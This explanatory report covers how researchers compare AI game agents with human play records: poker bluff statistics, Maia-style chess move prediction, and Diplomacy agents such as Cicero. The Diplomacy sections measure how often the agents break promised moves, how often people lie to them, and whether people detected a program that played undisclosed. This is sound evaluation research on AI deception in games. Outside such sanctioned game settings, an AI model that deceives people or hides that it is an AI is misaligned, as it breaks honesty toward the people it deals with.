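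Hand histories help with the second standard because folds are public. An archive can show how often people at given stakes fold to a bet of a given size, and an evaluator can use this to estimate which strategies would make money. The estimate is only a starting point, since people might respond differently once they noticed how the agent played. The estimate should also include rake. Averaged across hands, players in 2009 and 2010 lost 6.6 bb/100, all of it to rake, which would have turned a professional-sized edge of 5 bb/100 into a loss.

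### Which style statistics are comparable?

Poker players describe one another's style with statistics that tracking software calculates from the betting. These statistics stabilize over far fewer hands than winnings do. If a player enters 25% of pots, the standard error of that figure after 1,000 hands is 1.4 percentage points, while the standard error of the player's win rate is about 30 big blinds per 100 hands.

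| Statistic | Definition | Fair comparison with a human archive |
|---|---|---|
| VPIP | Share of hands in which the player chooses to put money in before the first shared cards | Yes, with equal table sizes, positions and stacks |
| Preflop raise rate | Share of hands in which the player raises at that stage | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Aggression factor | Bets and raises divided by calls | Yes, if opponents bet about equally often |
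| Fold to bet | Share of the bets a player faces to which they fold | Yes, for the same round and bet size |
| Showdown win rate | Share of hands won when players show their cards | Only against similar opponents |
| Bluffing rate | Share of bets made with weak cards | Not from ordinary logs |

The conditions in the last column matter because good players adapt to them. A person should play many more hands at a table of two than at a table of nine, because only one opponent might hold better cards. In *Poker Arena*, VPIP ranged from 14.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 32.0% for GPT-5.4, and the aggression factor from 0.69 for Kimi K2 to 3.34 for Grok 4. These figures are not directly comparable with records of ordinary online games, because the forced bets in each session rose until the starting stack was worth only 10 big blinds, compared with 100 in a typical online game, and short stacks call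 for a different style.

Definitions of aggression also vary. Suppose a player makes 20 bets or raises, 10 calls and 30 checks (staying in without betting). The aggression factor, which is bets and raises divided by calls, is 2. Potter van Loon and colleagues divide bets and raises by all voluntary bets, raises and calls, which gives 67%. Vals AI also counts checks in the denominator, which gives 33%. An evaluator should therefore recalculate the human and agent figures from the raw hands with the same program.

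No published study appears to compare language models with human hand histories on these statistics. Singla and colleagues list human baselines as future work. The closest work is an analysis of PokerBattle.ai by the poker player Victoria Livschitz. According to van der Hoeven, she found that the better models often played like regular online players before the first shared cards were dealt, but she judged this from experience, not from a matched sample. The open archive of 2009 hands would allow a proper comparison, at least with the players of that time.

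Matching human players' style would not show that an AI plays as well as they do. Among people, playing fewer hands and betting more aggressively both predict better results, but only weakly. In the study by Potter van Loon and colleagues, these two style measures, combined with past win rate, experience and tournament record, explained just 3.3% of the variation in later win rates. Models with very different styles also did well in Vals AI's test.

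### Bluffs and hidden cards

Hand histories are worst at recording bluffs, the behaviour that evaluators of deception most want to compare. A successful bluff makes everyone else fold, so the bluffer never has to show their cards. Failed bluffs are often missing too, because a player who bluffs early in a hand and meets resistance can fold later.

Suppose a person makes 100 bets on the second round of betting, 50 with strong cards and 50 as bluffs. Opponents can't tell them apart and fold to 40% of each, which leaves 30 strong hands and 30 bluffs. The person plays all the strong hands to the end, but gives up on 20 of the bluffs and shows only the other 10. The log then contains the cards for 30 strong hands and 10 bluffs, a bluffing rate of 25%, although the true rate was 50%. An evaluator who has all of the agent's cards might find that it bluffs 50% of the time and wrongly conclude that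 it bluffs twice as often as people do.

The simplest remedy is to delete from the agent's log every card that a human log would not have shown, and calculate both rates the same way. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't recover the true rates. Someone who bluffs on 25 of 100 bets and never gives up would also show a rate of 25%, so two players can have the same visible rate while one bluffs twice as often as the other.

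Bets in the last round are more informative. If the opponent calls, the bettor has no later chance to give up, and the opponent decides whether to call without seeing the bettor's cards. For a given bet size, the called hands are therefore a reasonable sample of all the hands the bettor bet. The evaluator should keep bet sizes separate because people fold more often to large bets. If players prefer large bets for bluffing, a pooled sample will contain too few bluffs.

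Even a hand history that includes every player's cards doesn't show what a player intended. Livschitz found that many apparent bluffs in PokerBattle.ai were mistakes by models that had misread their hands as strong. Singla and colleagues address this by having another language model read the player's written reasoning and decide whether each bet with a weak hand was deliberate. Human logs contain no such reasoning, so researchers can use them to compare how often people and agents bet with weak cards, but not how often they meant to deceive.

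## Can logs tell whether an agent plays like a human of a given skill?

A rating depends only on results, so an agent with a human's rating may still choose moves that hardly any human would. To test whether an agent plays like people of a certain skill, evaluators have to look at its individual moves. Most chess positions after the opening occur only once in the logs, so evaluators can seldom look up what people did in the same position. Instead, they compare the agent's moves with those that a model of human play predicts for people of that skill. Nearly all of this work concerns chess, where the logs are largest.

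### How Maia predicts human moves

Maia, the human model that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built from Lichess games, borrows its design from AlphaZero, a program that learned which moves win by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength. Maia instead learns to predict the moves people play. It has nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. A network receives the current position and the last 12 half-moves (six by each player), gives every move a probability, and outputs the most probable one. It doesn't search, that is, try out moves and replies before choosing. Adding even a small search lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

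Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's top move is the one the person played. The researchers measured it on about 500,000 positions per band. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players have memorized, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to 52.9%, while random guessing among about 30 legal moves would match the person's move about 3% of the time.

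Each network's accuracy peaks once, close to the ratings of the players whose games it learned from. Maia-1100 does best on players in the 1200s, at 50.8%. Maia-1900 does best on players in the 1900s, at 52.9%, and falls to 46% on players in the 1100s.

Weakened engines make different mistakes from weak players and show no such peak in accuracy. Fifteen versions of Stockfish, each limited to looking a certain number of half-moves ahead, matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. Versions of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matched at most 46%, and their accuracy hardly varied with the players' ratings. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

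### Maia-2, Allie and newer models

Networks trained separately can disagree for reasons unrelated to skill. Maia-1200 might miss a good move that both Maia-1100 and Maia-1300 find, but people seldom improve that way. Tang and colleagues therefore built Maia-2 as one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In 27% of positions, Maia-2's probability of choosing the correct move rose without reversal as the rating of the player to move increased, compared with 1% for the original networks. Maia-2 was also more accurate on Maia's test positions, averaging 53.3% against 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's choice in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

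*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Allie was trained on 91 million fast games, and it also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, but tended to be too short. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. Over 40 moves, that 0.1% could add up to a 4% chance of resigning too early.

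These extra predictions give an evaluator more to compare, but thinking time is hard to interpret because a language model's response time depends on the hardware and how busy the provider is, as well as on the position.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on the Allie study's test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games.

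| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million across nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The test is somewhat unfair to Maia-2, which was trained on slower games and takes only the current position as input. Earlier positions help because they show what a player has been planning. Monroe and colleagues found that giving Maia-3 the previous seven positions raised its accuracy substantially, but giving it 31 brought no significant further gain.

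*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger claim, a 25% improvement over Maia. Its model tracks how far each player has followed textbook advice, such as controlling the centre and castling early. But the result covers only the openings of intermediate players, and the standard tests leave out much of the opening.

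Maia-3's predictions are less reliable for the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely, then trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. For blitz players rated at least 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, which suggests that calculation explains some elite moves that pattern recognition misses. Carlson first removed accounts that carried the BOT title or had been flagged by Lichess for breaking its rules. Above 3000, these accounts supplied 76% to 98% of the raw data, depending on the sample, so a "human model" trained on unfiltered games at that level would mostly imitate engines. The cleaned test data for that level came from only 105 people.

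### Finding the band that fits best

To turn these models into a test, an evaluator takes the positions an agent faced and looks up the probability that each band's model gave to the move the agent chose. Multiplying the probabilities shows how likely the whole series of moves would be for a player in that band. Because the product soon becomes tiny, evaluators add logarithms instead:

*L(b) = ln p_b(m₁) + ln p_b(m₂) + … + ln p_b(mₙ)*

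Here *p_b(m₁)* is the probability that the model for band *b* gives to the agent's first move. The band with the highest total, which is the one closest to zero, fits best. Suppose an agent makes five moves and three models give them these probabilities:

| Agent's move | 1100 model | 1500 model | 1900 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recaptures a knight | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Develops a bishop | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
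| Takes a pawn it should leave alone | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Makes a quiet rook move | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Trades queens | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Log-likelihood | −6.39 | −5.64 | −6.05 |

The recapture is weak evidence of skill because players at every level usually make it. The pawn capture is typical of weaker players and the rook move of stronger ones. The 1500 model, which lies between the other two, fits the five moves best, but they are only 1.5 times as likely under it as under the 1900 model, and 2.1 times as likely as under the 1100 model. If the three bands were equally plausible beforehand, the probabilities are now 47% for 1500, 31% for 1900 and 22% for 1100. Five moves are too few to identify the band, but if the 1500 model kept the same average advantage for 100 moves, the odds against the 1900 model would be about 3,800 to 1.

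Suppose the same agent has earned a rating of 1900 from its results. That rating and the best-fitting band can both be right. Many moves barely affect who wins, so the agent could choose those moves as a 1500-rated player does and still score like a 1900-rated player by seldom missing a winning tactic. Reporting the band along with the rating shows how the agent plays without understating its strength.

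Some band always fits best, even if the agent doesn't play like any human. The evaluator should therefore also compare the agent's average log-likelihood per move with that of real players in the band, using games that weren't in the model's training data. For Maia-2, Tang and colleagues report a figure equivalent to an average of about −1.40 for human players, roughly what a choice among four equally likely moves would give. An agent that averages −2.5 under its best-fitting band doesn't play like the people in any band. A few very strange moves can produce such an average, since a move with a probability of 0.001 adds −6.9 to the total, so the evaluator should look at those moves separately.

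An average log-likelihood well above the human range is also a sign that the agent isn't choosing as people do. If people choose among three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, their average is −1.03, while an agent that always plays the most popular move gets −0.69.

### How well the test works on people

In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) tried the basic method on games between people in seven rating bands. When they used the first 16 half-moves, the best-fitting model belonged to the right band 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. With 100 half-moves, accuracy fell to 26.8% despite the extra data, and in the top band it fell from 43.3% to 15.3%. The researchers suggest that beginners and experts are less predictable after the opening. The simplicity of the models may matter more, because they use only the last four half-moves and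 not the board. Those moves are often enough to identify an opening but reveal little about a position thirty moves later.

Better models improve the results greatly. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) averages the likelihood of a player's moves under each of the nine Maia networks. It combines these nine averages with the output of a separate strength estimator and the size of the player's mistakes, as measured by an engine. Another model then assigns the games to one of eight rating bands, each 200 points wide.

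| Games used | Correct band | Correct or neighbouring band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 74.3% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 86.2% | 100% |

Without the separate strength estimator, accuracy with 20 games was still 78.5%. In Go, the same approach identified the correct band out of 11 with 91.7% accuracy from 20 games.

Kuboki and colleagues used more than the best-fitting band, and their Go results show why relying on that band alone can waste information. A model of 7-dan players assigns similar likelihoods to the moves of 8-dan and 9-dan players, the two highest levels in the study. A model of much weaker 1-dan players separates the two levels better, because it assigns lower likelihoods to the 9-dan players' moves. An evaluator should therefore look at the likelihoods from all the bands, including those far below the agent's.

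These success rates may be too optimistic for a single agent. The researchers drew each set of 20 games at random from all the players in a band, so personal habits largely cancelled out. A single agent has the same habits in all 20 games, so if it tends to trade queens early, for example, adding more games won't correct the resulting error.

### piKL and the trade-off with strength

It might seem that an agent has to play worse to play more like people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested this with an algorithm called piKL, which weighs good results against closeness to a human model. It chooses its move probabilities π to maximize

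*expected result − λ × Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))*

where τ(a) is the probability that the human model gives to move *a*. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the agent's probabilities equal the human model's and grows as they move apart. The penalty weight λ sets how much this difference matters. With a very large λ the agent copies the human model, and with λ at zero it ignores the human model and seeks only the best result. For a single decision, the solution is to make each π(a) proportional to

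*τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)*

where Q(a) is the expected result of the move.

Suppose people play move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, although A's expected score is 0.50 and B's is 0.60. With λ at 1, the agent plays B 22% of the time, almost the same as people do. With λ at 0.1, it plays B 40% of the time, and with λ at 0.01, it almost always plays B. At 0.1, the agent scores better than people do, but its most likely move is still A, so its move-matching accuracy is the same as the human model's. This is one way an agent can become stronger without predicting people any worse.

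In chess and Go, the researchers used a standard tree search in which one setting serves as λ. At the best settings, search raised accuracy at predicting human moves from 51.1% to 51.3% for Maia-1100, from 53.2% to 54.3% for Maia-1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for a Go network trained on professional games. With some settings that improved prediction, the network with search also won over 90% of games against the same network without it, an advantage of about 380 Elo points. The network without search chose its moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it sometimes played poor ones.

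McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made predictions less accurate. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the search settings, because an ordinary engine's search gives too little weight to the human model. They reproduced the drop by weakening the penalty for departing from that model, which lowered Maia-1100's accuracy to 47.4%.

In Diplomacy all seven players move at once, so piKL runs the calculation for every player over many rounds, adjusting each player's choices to the others', and uses the average. The tests used games without messages. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as often as the human model did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and predicted people's orders better. Staying somewhat close to human play helped the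 agent win, perhaps because its opponents had learned from people. Agents trained with piKL later entered Diplomacy tournaments with human players.

High move-matching accuracy therefore doesn't show that an agent is only as strong as people. Zhang and colleagues found the same when Allie played people rated about 2500. Without search, Allie performed like a player rated 2136. With a search that did more computation where people would think longer, it performed at 2528, almost 400 points higher, but its move-matching accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

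### Why the most likely move can be too good

A model trained to predict human moves can be stronger than the people it learned from if it always plays the most likely move. Suppose five players face the same five positions, and each makes one mistake, in a different position. In every position, four of the five play the correct move, so a model that plays the most common move makes no mistakes.

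Jacob and colleagues suggest this is why the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Maia performed at 1251 against opponents rated about 1100, even though it used the network closest to their rating. Allie, which chose moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, performed at 1134. The two models differ in other ways, but random choice brings back some human mistakes.

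The problem reverses for strong players, whose moves depend more on calculation. Jacob and colleagues describe Maia-1900 as hundreds of rating points weaker than the people it imitates, except in the fastest games. The number in a Maia network's name is the rating level of the players it was trained on, so an evaluator who uses the network as an opponent should measure its own rating separately.

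Variation in human play also limits how accurately a model can predict moves. In the position where people's choices split 50–30–20, no model can be right more than half the time, even if it knows the probabilities exactly. A second person from the same group would match the first only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). An agent that varies its moves just as people do would also score 38%, lower than one that always plays the most common move. Nobody knows the limit for chess as a whole, but Maia-3's 57.1% shows that the original Maia was well below it.

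One alternative is to compare distributions of moves. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to imitate 16 chess champions. Adding search reduced the model's accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3% but made its moves more like the champions' by their measure, which is zero for identical distributions and fell from 0.141 to 0.101. Two samples of the same champion's games differed by 0.046.

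The result is a useful warning about accuracy but weak evidence that search made the model more human. The measure sorts moves into a 15-by-15 grid by their general character and doesn't check whether the model made each kind of move in the right position. The researchers also warn that search may simply have smoothed the distribution. Jacob and colleagues used search with similar settings and lost little or no accuracy, so the steep drop in accuracy here may be specific to this program. A more direct test would run an agent many times from the same position and compare the spread of its choices with the probabilities from a human model.

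### Similar moves for different reasons

A model can reproduce a beginner's mistakes while still encoding the information a beginner would miss. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but plays the best move at its highest. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from the network's internal activity, whether each of 172 features, such as a threat to a particular piece, was present on the board. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting.

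The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which converts its internal activity into a move. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the network contained the information needed for the better move even when it was playing like a novice. This shows that an agent's weak moves are poor evidence of what it could do under another setting or prompt, and Jiao and colleagues recommend testing a model under several of them. The experiment doesn't prove that Maia-2 differs from human novices, who may also notice some threats and fail to respond.

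Agents can also seem human without having learned from human moves. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), 12 people rated at least 1700 played a language model that reads the internal state of a chess program. They took it for a person in 61% of trials. When they played a version that received verbal summaries instead, they identified it as a program 72% of the time. These figures are uncertain because there were only 12 judges. An agent can also pass such a test with plausible moves, even if a likelihood test would show that they fit no rating band.

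### How far can a human model replace people?

Some evaluators already use models of human play in place of people. *ChessArena* (2025) uses Maia-1100 as its human baseline and reports that none of the language models it tested won a game against Maia-1100. Newer language models are much stronger, but the more lasting problem is that Maia-1100 plays better than 1100-rated people, which makes the human baseline too high.

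Human models are most reliable in positions like those common in their training data, and an unusual agent may lead them into other kinds of position. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) used Maia as the human member of a human–machine team, then checked whether it still showed human biases. Maia still preferred captures and checks, as people do, but it avoided backward moves no more than Leela did, although people often overlook such moves. A model can therefore keep some human biases and lack others, and you can't tell which from its overall accuracy.

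People also learn during a match. Someone who loses twice to the same trap will probably avoid it the third time, but a model with fixed weights may lose to it in every game. An agent that relies on the trap would then look stronger against the model than against people. An evaluator could test for this by having a few people and the model each play the agent repeatedly, then checking whether only the people's results improve.

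## What do Diplomacy records say about an agent's cooperation and betrayal?

Diplomacy players need one another's support but are free to break their promises, so records of the game should be a good source of evidence about cooperation and betrayal. But most published comparisons between agents and people use the final score, which reflects cooperation only indirectly.

### Scores with seven players

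The points in each game add up to 100%, so the average share is always one seventh, or 14.3%. An outright winner takes everything. For draws, many competitions use sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player with *C* supply centres receives

*C² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)*

If four surviving players hold 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres, sum-of-squares scoring divides each player's squared centre count by the total of 318, giving them about 45%, 31%, 15% and 8%. Draw-size scoring would give each of them 25%. The choice of scoring system can noticeably change an agent's result. SearchBot, an agent for games without messages, averaged 26.6% against people in games that mostly used draw-size scoring. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, calculate that it would have averaged 30.9% under sum-of-squares scoring.

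The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the opponents' average adds no information beyond Cicero's own score. Cicero averaged 25.8%, which left 74.2% for its six opponents, an average of 12.4% each. Any player who scores more than 25% has more than double the average of the other six.

An agent's score also depends on how those six treat it. Gray and colleagues tested SearchBot at several kinds of table.

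| The six opponents | SearchBot's average score |
|---|---|
| Albert, a program with hand-written rules | 69.3% |
| DipNet, the imitation of human play by Paquette and colleagues | 51.1% |
| People on webDiplomacy | 26.6% |
| BRBot, a program designed to beat a model of human play | 17.2% |

An agent can also score badly because its play is incompatible with that of its opponents, whatever their strength. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, by self-play with no human games. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, less than an equal share, but one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Two versions of DORA from separate training runs also did badly when each played among copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

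A low score against people in Diplomacy can mean that an agent plays badly or that it doesn't share their conventions. Conventions probably matter because a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Players who always cooperate in one way form a stable group, and a newcomer who expects a different way gets no help.

### Rating players and choosing whom to keep

Gray and colleagues wanted SearchBot to learn from the better players on webDiplomacy, so they had to rate them. They split each game into pairs of players and recorded which of the two got the better result. They then looked for the ratings *s* that minimize

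*Σ −ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + λ‖s‖*

where the sum covers every pair in which player *i* did better than player *j*, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the predicted chance of that result. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of doing better, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The last term, called regularization, penalizes extreme ratings, and λ sets how strongly. A player who won their only game therefore keeps a moderate rating until there is more evidence.

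Gray and colleagues found these ratings more plausible than Elo or TrueSkill ratings. However, the pairwise results from a seven-player game, of which there are up to 21, are not independent, since a single betrayal can put the victim behind all six other players. The formula also ignores which country each person played, so someone who often drew Austria will seem weaker than they are until they have played many games.

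Researchers disagree about which players to drop from the training data. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet only on the orders of powers that finished with at least seven supply centres. Gray and colleagues kept only players with above-average ratings, but included the games those players lost. Gray and colleagues accept that learning from winners makes sense for an agent that only imitates. But their agent, SearchBot, chooses its orders by predicting what everyone else will do, including players who are about to lose, and training only on winners gives a model too few examples of how losers play.

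Cicero's developers also trained its message-writing model on weaker players' messages. They gave the model each sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5, then set the rating to 5 during games so that the model would imitate the best players (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

For a human baseline, selecting games by outcome is the more serious problem. Suppose a player betrays an ally in 100 of 200 games, and finishes with seven or more centres in 60 of those 100 games and in 30 of the other 100. If only the games with seven or more centres are kept, 60 of the remaining 90 contain a betrayal, so the betrayal rate appears to be 67% instead of 50%. Selecting by rating avoids this error, but the baseline then describes only the stronger players.

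Some archives have been filtered in several ways. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), webDiplomacy's administrator supplied 4,000 games. He selected players with more than five games, more than one win, a win rate above 5%, and sufficiently high ratings for skill and reliability. He also excluded games in which someone failed to submit orders. This exclusion makes the records cleaner, but it may remove games in which a betrayed player gave up and left.

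### Four trials against people

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Facebook, later Meta, tested a series of agents against people.

| Agent | Form of the game | Games | What the opponents knew | Agent's score | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | Seven players, no messages | 116 | The agent played anonymously | 26.6% | 14.3% |
| DORA | Two players, no messages | 26 | They were playing a program | 87% | 50% |
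| Diplodocus-High | Seven players, no messages | 50 | One player was a program, but not which | 27% | 14.3% |
| Cicero | Seven players, with messages | 40 | Nothing about that game until the research ended | 25.8% | 14.3% |

SearchBot joined ordinary games on webDiplomacy, most of which allowed a day for each turn. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57, and its average score was nearly four standard errors above an equal share. The researchers fixed bugs and improved the agent during the three-month trial, so the score combines several versions. "Human-level" here means compared with one site's players in games without messages. The site's semi-official rating system ranked SearchBot 17th of 901 players in those games, which is the "top 2%" that Gray and colleagues report.

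Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play against six copies of SearchBot. Over 35 games, the experts' average score was 5.7%, compared with 39.1% against six copies of DipNet. This suggests that SearchBot is hard to exploit, but a person facing six copies of one program may also do worse because they don't share its conventions. In other games, the researchers noticed a weakness in cooperation that the scores don't measure. SearchBot sometimes kept attacking potential allies when the remaining players needed to unite against someone who was about to win.

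The DORA trial used a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which leaves no room for cooperation. The researchers contacted top players of this version, and five took part, ranked from 1st to 29th on webDiplomacy. They could practise against the agent as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Subtracting an estimate of the luck in its own random choices lowered its overall score from 87% to 78%, still far above 50%. Bakhtin and colleagues call this superhuman, and the evidence is good for the two-player game. But the trial did not test alliances, and a seven-player version of DORA later scored only 13% against people.

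That result comes from a 200-game tournament described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, and paid them by the hour so that nobody could earn more by secretly teaming up. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. Two of the agents were versions of Diplodocus, which used an extension of piKL to stay close to human play.

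Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points. They ranked first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The person in second place averaged 25%, with a standard error of 6 points, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The researchers claim only that Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group, and say the results don't prove that it is better than the best humans.

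Three experts then assessed how well the agents cooperated, without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about Diplodocus-High's cooperation. One rated it low, another praised it in one game but criticized it in others, and the third called it good. Each expert reviewed different games, so they may have seen different behaviour. An evaluator could get firmer evidence by counting alliances and betrayals in the orders from all 200 games. The human baseline would be unusually fair because the people played in the same games as the agents.

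Cicero's 2022 trial in an online league added messages between players. Games stopped after the game year 1908 if nobody had won. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the agent's presence secret, partly because players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the program to attack it. No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognized Cicero, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

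Cicero's "top 10%" refers to league participants who played more than one game. Someone with only two games could rank almost anywhere, because a standard error of 4 points over 50 games, as in the Diplodocus tournament, corresponds to 20 points over two. Cicero's second place among the 19 participants with at least five games is more informative. Cicero also came first of 21 in a tournament within the league, but participants were ranked by their best three games out of at most six. This favours those who play more games, and only six participants played at least five.

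### Cicero against players who knew about it

An agent's strong results in games with messages don't show that the messages helped. In one test of this, Stewart and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages from old games, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies of Cicero may already coordinate well without talking, so messages could matter more among people.

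Next, they organized 24 games with two to four people each, and Cicero played the remaining countries. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them that a program was taking part. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it and the people were equally good. Whichever country it played, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did, though the gap for Italy was only 4.1 to 3.9.

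To measure persuasion, Stewart and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks and recorded Cicero's plans at the same stage. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient's final orders included it and the original plan did not. People and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages.

| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
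|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Human players were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when the recipient was also human. Distrust may explain part of the gap, because players knew that some of the others were programs and may have discounted suggestions they thought came from one. The experiment therefore measures how people responded to Cicero's suggestions in these conditions, not necessarily how good the suggestions were.

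Players also guessed which opponents were Cicero. Their average F-score, which combines the share of Cicero's seats they found with the share of their accusations that were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Stewart and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such agents may be present. But Cicero held most of the seats, so if the F-score measures how well players detected it, someone who accused every opponent would score about 0.8 without any skill. Players may have learned to recognize Cicero, or they may have become more willing to suspect everyone. The share of humans they wrongly accused would help to distinguish these explanations.

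### Does Cicero break its word less often than people?

Stewart and colleagues used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the final orders. The software recorded a broken commitment when a player didn't make a promised move. In messages to people, the rate of broken commitments was 1.5% for human senders and 0.76% for Cicero. In messages to Cicero, it was 1.2% for human senders and 0.57% for Cicero. The researchers conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero.

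That conclusion depends on counting per message. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game for each seat it held, and people sent about 107. Counting per player nearly removes the difference, since the software found 1.4 broken commitments per game for people and 1.3 for Cicero. The most useful figure would be the share of promises that each side broke. A player who sends many friendly messages that contain no promises can have a low rate per message even if they break every promise they make.

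The software is also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. If it misreads people's casual messages more often than Cicero's, those errors could explain some of the difference per message. It also misses broken alliances that involved no promise of a specific move.

### How often people lie

The best-known figures on human lying come from the University of Maryland's 12 annotated games. *PU-Lie* (2025), a study of lie detection, reports that about 4.5% of their messages are lies. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which combines several deception datasets, reports under 5% for a version with over 13,000 messages. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reports that lies about moves make up less than 1.7% of messages. Most lies therefore concern something else, and software that compares promised moves with orders would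 miss them.

People in the Cicero games also labelled their messages, and they marked 318 of 7,395 (4.3%) as lies. This is close to the 4.5% in the Maryland games, but partly by coincidence, because Stewart and colleagues used a broader definition that included hedging about alliances. The Maryland games also contain more lies per player, about nine per game assuming seven players in each, compared with between four and five in the Cicero games.

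People lied more to Cicero than to one another, but the published percentages exaggerate the ratio. Stewart and colleagues divide both counts of lies by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people. People sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another, so dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives a smaller ratio.

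| Recipient | Messages from people | Labelled as lies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 5,151 | 273 | 5.3% |
| People | 2,276 | 45 | 2.0% |

The ratio falls from about six to under three. An evaluator measuring how often an agent lies to people should compare that rate with the 2.0%, though that figure is based on only 45 lies, told in unusual games where most of the players were programs.

None of these figures is a betrayal rate, since lying and betrayal can each occur without the other. To calculate one, an evaluator would have to apply the definition by Niculae and colleagues to complete logs. The evaluator should then report both the share of friendships that end in betrayal and the number each player forms, because an agent that never supports anyone would have no betrayals despite cooperating poorly.

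### Can an agent's messages be labelled in the same way?

Human players labeled their own messages as honest or dishonest when they sent them. They may have forgotten to mark a lie or been reluctant to admit one, but they knew whether they were lying. Cicero did not label its messages, so Stewart and colleagues have no count of its lies to compare with the 318 that people reported.

Labels from recipients show whom people distrusted, so they are a poor substitute for evidence of who lied. People suspected that 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. This doesn't establish that Cicero lied twice as often, because recipients caught only five of the 45 lies that people told one another. They would have caught about three if they had suspected 7.1% of messages at random.

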